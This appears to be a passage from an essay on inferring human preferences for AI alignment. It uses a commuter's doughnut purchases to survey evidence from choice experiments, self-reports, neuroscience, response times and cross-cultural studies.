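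Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the results rule by rule. They asked whether people changed their choices more often to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite, and found clear evidence of this only for the first two rules in the table. They then tested the first rule on 451 new participants and confirmed the result, with smaller effects. Their doubts about the other rules are not all equally well supported. For the rule about repeating the same choice, for example, the original data contained only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, too few for a useful comparison.

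The evidence is weaker for the rule about mixing in a third lottery, which is closely related to the one Savage broke. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 people. People changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Some may have just deferred to whichever rule they had endorsed.

### People who stand by their choices

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design made the rules look too attractive. They left out the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let everyone revise, including people who had never endorsed a rule. They also displayed the lotteries in a way that could reveal a reason for breaking a rule, as in this pair:

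| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and Lottery 2 has only a 38% chance, so Lottery 1 has better odds. But someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of getting nothing and seeing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who would hate that might have a good reason to take Lottery 2.

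In the main experiment, 237 people considered four rules and endorsed them 61% of the time on average. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if they kept breaking the rule and didn't endorse it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these descriptions were intentional, but for the rule about better odds, mistakes and intentional violations were about equally common.

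This shows how much the share of "mistakes" depends on whom researchers count and what they show them. It doesn't directly contradict Nielsen and Rehbeck, who studied revisions only by people who had endorsed a rule and so left out those who had rejected it from the start. Both experiments also rest on the assumption that people's final answers, given after seeing their earlier ones, best show what they want. Nielsen and Rehbeck state this assumption openly.

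Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment, which used problems like Allais's, had already suggested that not everyone follows Savage. They gave 29 people an argument against their initial answers, and many continued to break Savage's rule. The choices were hypothetical and the sample was small, but Bayle and colleagues point to a recent replication in which 147 people chose for real money. About 41% broke the rule before reading an argument, and about 41% did so afterwards.

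Many individuals changed their minds, though. Of the 60 people who had broken the rule and then read an argument for it, 32 switched to following it. Of the 87 who had followed the rule and then read Allais's argument against it, 31 switched to the pattern he defended. An overseer that asked people only after showing them one of these arguments would partly measure the argument's effect.

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) defend Savage's reasoning as a way for someone to correct their own choices, but they don't think it shows that behavioral scientists can identify other people's errors. Savage's change of mind is good evidence that he had made a mistake, but much weaker evidence that someone who has heard his argument and disagrees is making one.

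### Unreliable answers

People may also be wrong about why they chose something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their behavior and instead give a plausible explanation. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

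People can even explain choices they didn't make. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed the switch only about a quarter of the time. When they missed it, many gave reasons for choosing the face they had been handed, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had. This effect is called choice blindness.

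The experiments used identical stockings and unfamiliar faces, which are easy to be wrong about, and the commuter would surely notice if someone swapped their doughnut for an apple. But to tell a lapse from a preference, the overseer needs to know why the commuter bought the doughnut, and the experiments cast doubt on people's reports of their reasons. Asking the commuter what they would like is probably safer than asking whether the smell made them buy it.

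People can give conflicting answers even to simple questions about what they prefer. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose between a bet with a better chance of winning and a bet with a larger prize, and later to put a price on each. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. An overseer would therefore rank the bets differently depending on whether it asked these people to choose a bet or to price each one.

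The order of questions also affects people's answers. In a 1948 survey, about 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters from abroad. About 73% said so when they had first been asked about admitting American reporters to the Soviet Union. The first question may have reminded people of a principle of fairness they really held, or it may have made them reluctant to look inconsistent.

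People may also give a sincere and stable answer to the wrong question. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave survey respondents hypothetical pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The answers usually agreed, but there were systematic exceptions, which a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to explain. So if someone takes a job they expect to enjoy less, the overseer shouldn't conclude that they made a mistake, because they may want something other than their own happiness.

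### Which report should win?

Suppose the commuter says on Sunday that they want to eat well, says at the bakery that the doughnut is worth it, and says the next morning that they regret it. Trusting the Sunday report or the bakery report requires the same kind of assumption as trusting choices made in advance or on the spot. Asking the commuter to decide between the reports produces another report.

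When asked the morning after, the commuter knows what the doughnut was like and how they feel about it, but people looking back can confuse a bad choice with bad luck. Someone whose house didn't burn down may regret paying for fire insurance, even though buying it was sensible. Armstrong distinguishes regretting an outcome from regretting the decision itself, as when someone says they knew it was wrong at the time. An overseer could count only regret about decisions as evidence of a mistake, but it would have to trust people's memories of what they knew.

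Taking a majority vote of the commuter's answers doesn't help either. If the overseer asks every hour for a day, the commuter might answer 23 times in favor of eating well and once in favor of a doughnut, mostly because the commuter spends so little of the day near a bakery.

Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences*, suggests distinguishing inconsistent behavior that people endorse from inconsistent behavior that they themselves judge to be mistaken. Changing your mind for reasons you accept is then not a mistake, but leaving an umbrella on the train is, because you would call it one yourself. But a commuter might endorse a purchase at six in the evening and consider it a mistake at breakfast, so anyone using this distinction still has to choose which judgment counts.

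An overseer could give more weight to informed or reflective judgments. But informed people's answers can depend on which argument they have just read. The overseer could present both sides, but it would still have to decide how to present them and when to stop. Favoring reflective people can also change which choices count as mistakes. For the rule about mixing in a third lottery, Nielsen and Rehbeck found in an online experiment that people with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices to fit the rule about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). People with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% against 30%).

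### Letting a language model ask

Language models make it easy to ask follow-up questions, which could help an overseer learn when a remark is sincere. In a 2023 paper, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues had models interview people about topics such as what they like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews were often more informative about people's later judgments than instructions those people had written themselves. Participants also said that the questions raised considerations they hadn't thought of.

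The interviews are useful for finding out what someone would say about a new case. But the researchers scored them by how well they predicted people's other answers, so a model could score perfectly by predicting that the commuter will always exaggerate their interest in healthy food. And when a question raises a new consideration, the commuter's answer may express a preference they already had or one that the question has just created.

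An overseer could check for this by starting one interview with health and another with pleasure. If the commuter reaches the same conclusion in both, the opening question probably didn't cause it. Both interviews could still contain the same exaggeration, so agreement is evidence that the answer is stable, but not necessarily that it is true.

### When reports help

The overseer learns more from a report when the person would be less likely to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a commuter who wants to eat well would express regret with a probability of 0.9, and one who loves doughnuts would do so out of politeness with a probability of 0.3. One such remark then favors the conclusion that the commuter wants to eat well by three to one. Ten independent remarks would favor it by 3^10, or 59,049, to one. But if politeness is a fixed habit that only some doughnut lovers have, ten remarks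 favor it by only three to one.

The overseer therefore learns more from hearing a remark under different pressures than from hearing it repeated under the same ones. The commuter's regret is better evidence if they express it to a friend who bakes doughnuts than if they express it to a doctor. Asking people to back their answers with money, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, can also help, although it doesn't remove confusion or self-deception.

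The overseer also needs a source for probabilities such as 0.9 and 0.3. It could measure how often people express regret when hardly anyone disputes what they wanted, such as when they pay too much for electricity. Using those rates for doughnuts assumes that people are as candid about food as they are about bills. That may be false, but it is a general assumption that the overseer can make before hearing what the commuter says. If the overseer decides afterwards which remarks were sincere, it can make the reports support any conclusion.

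With such an assumption, reports can settle some cases. Almost everyone who leaves an umbrella on a train will call it a mistake, no matter how or when we ask. If the commuter regrets the doughnuts just as consistently, including at the bakery and after hearing the case for enjoying them, the assistant has good reason to choose another street. If they defend the doughnut every evening and regret it every morning, asking them does not resolve the overseer's conflict.

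## Can evidence from inside the brain settle it?

A commuter who defends the doughnut purchase every evening and regrets it every morning gives an overseer conflicting reports. The overseer could also examine the brain process that leads to the purchases and the reports, since that process can differ between two people who behave identically. Theorem 1 concerns only behavior, so it doesn't cover this evidence.

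Alice, the poker player in Armstrong and Mindermann's example, calls the bet under either of two programs. She has a full house of kings and tens. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. If she wants money, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above half. If she wants to flatter Bob, her program estimates it from his manner and calls if the chance is below half. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other.

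To read what Alice wants from her program, we rely on the names of the variables. Both programs call their estimate "P_win", but nothing in a brain is labeled. Suppose we found the second program in Alice's head without the names. We would see a number that falls as Bob gets more confident, and a rule to call when the number is below half. If the number is her estimated chance of winning, she calls in order to lose. If it is her estimated chance of losing, she thinks confident opponents are bluffing, and she calls in order to win.

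Armstrong and Mindermann recognize this as symbol grounding, the old problem of explaining what makes a symbol inside an agent stand for something outside it. We could check the number against the results of many hands. If it is usually high when Alice goes on to win, it is probably her estimate of her chance of winning. But it could also be a badly mistaken estimate of her chance of losing, and to rule that out, we have to assume her beliefs are roughly accurate, as Davidson's interpreter does. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we could tell what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards, but this already requires many normative assumptions about people.

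### Dopamine and surprise

Dopamine is a chemical that some brain cells use to communicate. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine cells in monkeys fire in a pattern that closely matches the reward prediction error, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the animal has just received, V(s) is the total reward it expected from its previous state, and V(s′) is the total it expects from its new one. If the commuter expects a doughnut worth 3 and finds the bakery closed, with nothing else to look forward to, the error is −3. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that 55 to 80% of the recorded cells fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected reward didn't come. A fully expected reward left their firing unchanged.

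Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning. Once a rat has learned that a tone predicts food, it normally learns nothing about a light added to the tone, because the food is no surprise. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine cells in this situation, and the rats did learn about the light.

If an overseer assumes that these cells compute δ from the commuter's reward function, a dip in firing at the closed bakery would exclude all three degenerate pairs. A commuter who fit any of those pairs would never be disappointed, because the reward is always 0 under the indifferent pair, 1 under the greedy pair and −1 under the anti-greedy pair.

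Neural firing doesn't rule out the reversed account, in which the commuter pursues the opposite of what they want. Negating the reward function also negates δ, so a burst of firing would be bad news to that commuter. We treat a burst as good news because animals go on to seek whatever caused it, but this inference already assumes that they pursue what they want.

Perfect recordings also wouldn't remove all the uncertainty that exists even when people are rational. The invented reward function from earlier gives 5 for turning left into the park and subtracts 5 for leaving it. A commuter who turns left gains 5 but now expects to lose 5. If they don't discount the future, the error is 5 − 5 = 0, the same as for a commuter who doesn't care which way they go.

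Measuring dopamine does little to distinguish someone who loves doughnuts from someone who can't resist them, because both should show a burst of dopamine when they unexpectedly smell the bakery.

Dopamine may not signal only value, either. Dudhabhate and Costa describe dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of similar value, and experiments in which dopamine drives learning without any reward. Some researchers explain part of this by proposing that different dopamine cells serve several value functions at once. If so, an overseer would have to decide how to weigh those functions. Others propose that dopamine signals what caused a reward, or how noticeable something is. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* also challenges the theory. It reports that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, which the usual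 models don't predict.

### Value signals behind the forehead

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, seems a more promising place to look for a reward function. Grabenhorst and Rolls argue in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex* that this region and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex represent the value of different things on a common scale, and that another network then turns those values into a choice. This looks much like a reward function followed by a planner. If the value signal was higher for walking past on an evening when the commuter bought a doughnut, the overseer could attribute the purchase to an error in the later stage.

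In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters' brains while they chose between foods. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked the value that people's choices implied, whether or not they showed self-control. It reflected both taste and health ratings in dieters with good self-control, but only taste ratings in the others.

The scans are compatible with two interpretations. The dieters with poor self-control may have wanted tasty food, as the value signal suggests, and chosen well. Or they may have wanted to be healthy, as their diet suggests, but their concern for health failed to affect the signal. Researchers also usually find value signals by looking for brain activity that rises with people's choices, bids or ratings. A signal chosen because it matches someone's purchases will tend to agree with those purchases, so it is weak evidence that the purchases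 were right.

### "Wanting" without "liking"

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found that the brain separates two things that usually go together. One is "wanting", the pull toward a reward, often triggered by a cue such as a smell. The other is "liking", the pleasure of getting the reward. They put both terms in quotation marks because the pull and the pleasure can each occur without awareness.

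Researchers measure "liking" in animals by watching their faces. Human infants, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, yet they reacted normally when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without increasing their "liking" for it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, gave normal pleasure ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about such rewards.

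In people, the pull can operate without pleasure or awareness. Cocaine users in one experiment could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had sampled them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An overseer that assumed they were rational would conclude that they valued the low dose. Evidence about the dopamine system gives the overseer a reason to consider another planner, one that responds to a pull the person neither enjoys nor notices.

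*Decision utility, the brain, and pursuit of hedonic goals* (Berridge and Aldridge, 2008) reinterprets some famous cases along these lines. In the 1960s doctors implanted an electrode in the brain of a young man known as B-19. He eagerly pressed the button that turned on the current, and protested when they took it away. Many people concluded that he felt intense pleasure. Berridge and Aldridge point out that the published reports never quote him saying that it felt good, and they think the current made him "want" to press again. The case is suggestive at best, because the records are sparse, as they admit, and the same reports do mention "feelings of pleasure".

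In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, Rolls (2025) calls the dissociation "apparent". On Rolls's theory, evolution specifies a goal once, and that goal explains both the effort to reach it and the feeling when it is reached. The pull of a cue is then a conditioned response added to the goal, and an overseer might assign that response to the planner. Berridge and Aldridge treat the same pull as a kind of utility, which sounds more like part of the reward function.

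### Which one is the reward?

Berridge and Aldridge distinguish how much someone expects to like an outcome (predicted utility) from how strongly they pursue it when they choose (decision utility). They define a choice as irrational if decision utility exceeds predicted utility, as when an addict takes a drug they don't expect to enjoy. Mistaken predictions and unusual tastes don't count as irrational.

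This rule is clear, but it is a definition that the experiments don't test. Berridge and Aldridge apply it only to choices about pleasure. Someone who gets up at night to comfort a crying baby may not expect to like it, and we wouldn't want an assistant to stop them. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* says that equating experienced pleasure with what is good takes "a separate value judgment".

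An experiment with salt shows why an overseer shouldn't always dismiss "wanting" either. According to *wanting and liking*, a review for AI safety researchers, Robinson and Berridge taught rats that a cue predicted a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to retreat from the cue. The researchers then gave them injections that mimicked a dangerous lack of sodium, and the rats approached the cue eagerly, although they had never needed salt before. An assistant that trusted only the rats' past experience would have kept the salt away when their bodies signaled a need for it.

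People can also separate the two for ordinary reasons. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, 28 people rated everyday items before and after a game in which they won half of them. They wanted the items less after winning them, presumably because they now had them.

Anatomy can show that "wanting" depends heavily on dopamine and that "liking" depends more on small clusters of cells that respond to opioids, the brain's own versions of drugs like morphine, but not which of the two an assistant should serve. The distinction might not help with our commuter, either. If the commuter buys doughnuts without enjoying them, the overseer has good reason to suspect a lapse. But most people who struggle to resist doughnuts enjoy them, so evidence of pleasure fits both a love of doughnuts and a weak will.

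### How long a choice takes

Response times are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings, and they also provide information about the process behind a choice. People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use this pattern to correct a mistake that can result from relying on choices alone.

Suppose the commuter's tastes vary from day to day. On 60% of evenings the doughnut is better by 1, and on the other 40% walking past is better by 3. The commuter buys a doughnut most evenings, but walking past is better by 0.6 on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. An overseer that assumed symmetric noise would wrongly infer that the commuter prefers doughnuts on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the noise can have any shape, choice frequencies reveal no preference.

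Response times can show the asymmetry. Suppose each decision takes 1 second divided by the size of the difference. The commuter then takes a second to buy and a third of a second to walk past. The quick refusals are a sign that the minority choice reflects strong preferences.

The general test looks at every possible deadline t. Let p be the probability of buying, F_buy(t) the share of purchases made by time t, and F_walk(t) the share of refusals made by then. The commuter prefers the doughnut on average if

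p × F_buy(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_walk(t) for every t

The test requires that, by every deadline, the commuter is at least as likely to have bought a doughnut as to have walked past. In the example, within half a second the commuter has walked past on 40% of evenings and bought on none, so the test fails and the overseer should withhold judgment. When the test succeeds, refusals can't outweigh purchases, because refusals strong enough to outweigh them would have been quicker. The test gives the right answer whenever symmetric noise produced the data, even if unrelated delays also affect the times.

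With symmetric noise, the overseer can also use response times to rank options that the person has never compared. If the person chooses z over another option with probability p, the overseer takes the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times for those choices of z. For example, suppose the commuter picks a doughnut over an apple 80% of the time and over a muffin 60% of the time. If the 25th percentile for the apple comparison is 1.2 seconds and the 67th percentile for the muffin comparison is 2 seconds, the longer time means that the muffin is closer to the doughnut in value, so the commuter prefers muffins to apples.

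All of this assumes that people choose whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, and that they choose faster when the difference in utility is larger. Under the first assumption, a systematic push from the smell of the bakery counts as part of what the commuter wants. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulses can affect response times independently of utility. A fast purchase could therefore reflect a strong impulse or a strong preference.

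### The 73 percent again

A more specific model of the decision process can remove another ambiguity. In the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options and chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries, b or −b. The average rate of accumulation, v, is the difference in value between the options. The Boltzmann formula with β = 2b gives the probability of choosing the first option, and the average time to choose is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

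The commuter who buys on 73% of evenings could have a β of 1, 2 or −1, and an observer could not tell which from the choices alone. With decision times as well, the observer could distinguish some of these values.

| β | Difference in value | Chance of buying | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | 0.23 |

The second commuter cares half as much and deliberates four times as long, so measuring decision times distinguishes them from the first. The third wants the opposite of what the first wants but accumulates evidence toward the worse option, so they make the same choices as the first. They also take the same time, because decision time depends on the size of the difference in value between the options, not on which option is better.

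AI researchers have begun to apply this model to the ratings they use to train chatbots. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study anonymous raters with different tastes. A bare majority may slightly prefer one answer while a minority strongly prefers the other, and standard training can't recover the average preference. Adding response times makes the average recoverable, even when each rater makes only one choice. In tests on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, the method nearly matched one given the correct boundary, while the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking.

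The proof assumes that all raters share the same boundary. If some raters are hasty, the method could overestimate how strong their preferences are. Standard training datasets also don't yet record response times.

Response times are especially useful when one option is much better than the other. People then choose it almost every time, so their choices barely show how much better it is. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are added. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model can't always adapt to a new type of person from their choices alone, but can when it also has their response times.

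### From brain activity to mental states

Suppose a scan of the commuter shows activity in a region that is often active when people resist temptation. It is natural to conclude that the commuter was resisting temptation. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack called this reverse inference in 2006 and pointed out that it is weak if the region is active in many other circumstances too. By Bayes' rule, the evidence is only as strong as the ratio

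P(activity | resisting temptation) / P(activity | doing something else)

Using a database of imaging studies, Poldrack calculated that this ratio was about 2.3 for Broca's area, a region famous for its role in language. Someone who thought a task was 50% likely to involve language would raise that to only 69% after seeing activity there.

In 2011 a newspaper article claimed that people love their iPhones. Its evidence was that the phones activated the insula, which it associated with love. Poldrack and dozens of colleagues replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies.

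Defenders of reverse inference mostly accept the calculation but dispute how weak the evidence must be. Florian Hutzler argued that the ratio can be much higher if we consider only the task being studied, since a region that does many things across experiments may do only one of them in that task. Edouard Machery argued that activity can still support one hypothesis over a specific rival, even if it doesn't make either one probable. Poldrack himself came to favor decoders, which are trained to identify mental states from patterns of activity across the whole brain.

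These replies are reasonable, but a decoder needs examples in which someone already knows the mental state. To recognize weakness of will, it would need correctly labeled scans of people who gave in to temptation and people who did what they wanted. An overseer that could label those scans would already have solved its problem for those people.

### Training machines on brain signals

Experiments that train AI systems on neural signals depend on labels in the same way. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated robot that had to pick up a cube and put it down. The recordings tracked blood flow in the brain by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. A network learned to predict from these signals whether the robot's action was good, and its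 predictions then adjusted the robot's training.

The signals sped up learning most when they were used to adjust the robot's estimates of each action's value. Using them to adjust the reward had little or no effect. The benefit shrank when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that it came from the brain signals.

But the labels compared each action with what a near-optimal policy would have done. Santaniello and colleagues assumed that participants would judge the robot by the same standard, and they acknowledge that this might be false. The network learned what brain activity looks like when a robot fails at a goal the researchers chose.

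Other experiments have used error-related potentials, electrical signals that *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) describes as occurring when the brain perceives an error. An overseer could learn to detect the signal from undisputed mistakes, such as when the commuter realizes that the umbrella is still on the train, and then look for it at the bakery. Finding it there would be some evidence that the commuter regards the purchase as a mistake while making it, and the signal would be harder to fake out of politeness than a remark. But it might also appear in someone who loves doughnuts and has absorbed other people's disapproval of them. Even if it didn't appear, the commuter might still sincerely regret the purchase at breakfast.

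### Where in the brain are a person's values?

Some theories point more directly to where a person's reward function might be. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two parts. In his theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain innate drives, such as hunger and concern for what others think of us, and supply the reward signal. The cortex and several other regions start with little knowledge and learn from that signal, much as an AI system learns from a reward function its designers wrote.

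If Byrnes is right, neuroscientists might eventually be able to write down the innate reward function, which would greatly narrow the set of possible planners. Explanations in which a commuter wants nothing, or wants to lose umbrellas, would not fit the brain's reward circuits. The overseer would also not have to guess how strongly sweetness affects a hungry brain.

But the innate reward function probably contains nothing as specific as "eat well". The commuter would have learned that goal, perhaps because being healthy seems attractive or because other people admire it. An assistant that served only the innate drives would favor the doughnut and treat the commuter's concern for health as a means to approval. Byrnes distinguishes the brain's reward signal from what a person comes to want. People often reject the idea of a drug that would maximize the signal, and it would be strange to call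 their refusal a mistake just because the signal is innate.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, another account from AI safety, instead traces people's values to what they learn. Past rewards build many separate influences on behavior, each active in certain situations. The smell of the bakery might activate an influence toward doughnuts, while planning a week's meals activates one toward vegetables. A complete map of these influences would explain why the commuter's choices conflict, but it would give the overseer two sets of wants and no rule for combining them. The overseer would also need a rule for weighing Armstrong's partial preferences, which are the comparisons people make in their mental models.

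Evidence from inside the brain can therefore show more than behavior can about how the commuter comes to buy the doughnut. It could show that the smell triggers the purchase, that the commuter expects little pleasure from it, and that thoughts of health have no influence at the bakery door. If the commuter also sincerely wished to stop, there would be a strong case for choosing another street, because the purchase would count as a lapse under almost any plausible normative assumption. If the scans instead showed that the commuter fully expects to enjoy the doughnut, does enjoy it, and also cares about eating well, the overseer would know a great deal about the conflict but would still have to decide whether to help the commuter get the doughnut or avoid it.

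## Do regularities shared across cultures help?

So far the overseer has studied the commuter's behavior, reports and brain. It could also study other people, because something true of nearly everyone might be a reasonable starting assumption about the commuter. People in different cultures might resemble one another in what they choose, what they value, or how they judge whether someone is acting sensibly. These similarities are easy to confuse, and each would help an overseer in a different way.

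| What people share | Example | What an overseer could use it to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | Taking a sure gain over a slightly better gamble | What someone will do in a situation it hasn't observed |
| Values | Thinking it good to help relatives | Which reward functions are likely |
| Judgments | Calling it a mistake to leave an umbrella on a train | Which planner-reward pairs are likely |

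Choices shared across cultures are the easiest regularities to measure, but they help least because they are only more behavior. An overseer that has seen little of the commuter's behavior can use them to infer the rest of the policy, but Theorem 1 already assumes that the overseer knows the whole policy.

### The same choices in many countries

Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on the answers of students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In one pair of questions, most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, most preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who maximized expected utility would never switch, since dividing both chances by four doesn't change which option is better.

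Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions, and 12 of 13 comparisons between questions came out as they had in 1979, though usually less strongly. Results varied more between questions than between countries. Prospect theory could account for about 91% of the choices and expected utility for about 44%. Results were weakest for the claim that people avoid risks when they stand to gain but take them when they stand to lose.

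In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) asked 13,629 people in 61 countries about sooner and later payments. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. If they took the $500, the researchers raised the later sum to $600 and then to $750. People elsewhere saw amounts based on local incomes. The researchers also looked for five kinds of inconsistency, such as taking $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one. About 54% of people showed at least one, and all five appeared in every country. Differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in how strongly people preferred earlier money, and 2 to 8% of the variation in the inconsistencies. The payments were hypothetical, which the researchers consider an acceptable substitute for real ones.

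A pattern found in every culture could reflect either a shared bias or a shared preference. People may take the sure 3,000 because they give certainty too much weight, or because they would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a sure gain. If both explanations predict the same answers from one person, they also predict the same answers from 4,098 people, so data from more countries doesn't help to choose between them.

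The pattern may also be a sensible response to circumstances. Ruggeri and colleagues found much stronger preferences for immediate money where inflation was very high. They describe such choices as rational in a bad financial environment. If prices rise by 50% a year, $750 in a year buys only what $500 buys today, so even a perfectly patient person has no reason to wait. An overseer that treated impatience as a human bias and corrected for it everywhere would lead some people to make choices that lose them money.

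But inflation may not explain most of the differences between countries. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes an earlier survey of students in 45 countries, in which discounting had little or no correlation with income, inflation or interest rates. Discounting seemed to depend more on how a culture thinks about the future. This doesn't show whether people in less patient cultures care less about the future or share a habit of neglecting it.

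An overseer can learn something about people's wants by comparing them, if it assumes that they all have the same planner. Suppose the commuter's colleagues walk past the bakery. A single planner would give the same policy to everyone who wanted nothing, so the commuter and the colleagues can't all want nothing. This rules out the indifferent pair as an account of everybody. But the greedy planner still fits the whole population, if each person's reward function rewards whatever that person does. The reversed account, in which everyone wants the opposite of what they pursue, also fits, because negating the shared planner and everyone's reward functions together changes nobody's behavior.

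### Values that most societies praise

One shared value could rule out that world. If the overseer is allowed to assume that people want to help their families, and it sees that they usually help them, it can conclude that people tend to pursue what they want, at least when it comes to their families.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies from around the world for moral judgments about seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property. The judgment was favorable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in the Pacific, where people could admire an open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages about Chuuk praised respect for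 property.

The method partly explains this near-perfect score. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and it is hard to describe someone as brave without approving. The accounts were also patchy, with approval of respecting property in 54 societies but of dividing resources fairly in only 9, which Curry and colleagues attribute partly to thin records and strict coding. Still, they found no society that considered any of the seven behaviors bad overall, which is useful evidence against the view that moral values have nothing in common. In a comment published with the paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people everywhere also moralize about sex, the treatment of the dead and hitting strangers, so a list based on cooperation leaves out much of morality.

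An overseer would have more trouble working out how strongly people hold each value and what they do when two values conflict, which Curry and colleagues couldn't measure. They had the impression that some societies put family before the wider group and others did the reverse. Suppose the commuter's brother owns the bakery. If helping a brother has a weight of 3 and health a weight of 2, the assistant should reserve a doughnut. If the weights are reversed, it should choose another street. Both sets of weights fit the finding that people everywhere approve of helping relatives.

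Cultures may also be growing less alike in their values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analyzed surveys of 406,185 people from 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged over that time, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, and especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. An overseer that relied on old surveys would overestimate how much people agree today.

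In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) look for common ground that changes more slowly. They treat human values as a combination of values we share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's list of seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. An AI would start with these as a rough guess about what people want and refine it by observing people. Sarma and Hay suggest that the AI might even learn much of the rest from literature, films and the internet.

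They expect that an AI with a better first guess would learn from fewer examples and so do less harm while learning. One of their examples is a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious but doesn't realize that the family loves it. A robot that started out expecting people to care for other creatures might need very few hints to learn not to cook the cat.

They also hope that cultures disagree less about values than they seem to. For example, if one friend wants Indian food and the other wants Italian, the first may want spice and the second noodles, so a Thai restaurant would suit both. This is plausible for some disputes. But when two groups want the same land, or when the commuter wants both the doughnut and a healthier diet, there may be no option that satisfies both desires.

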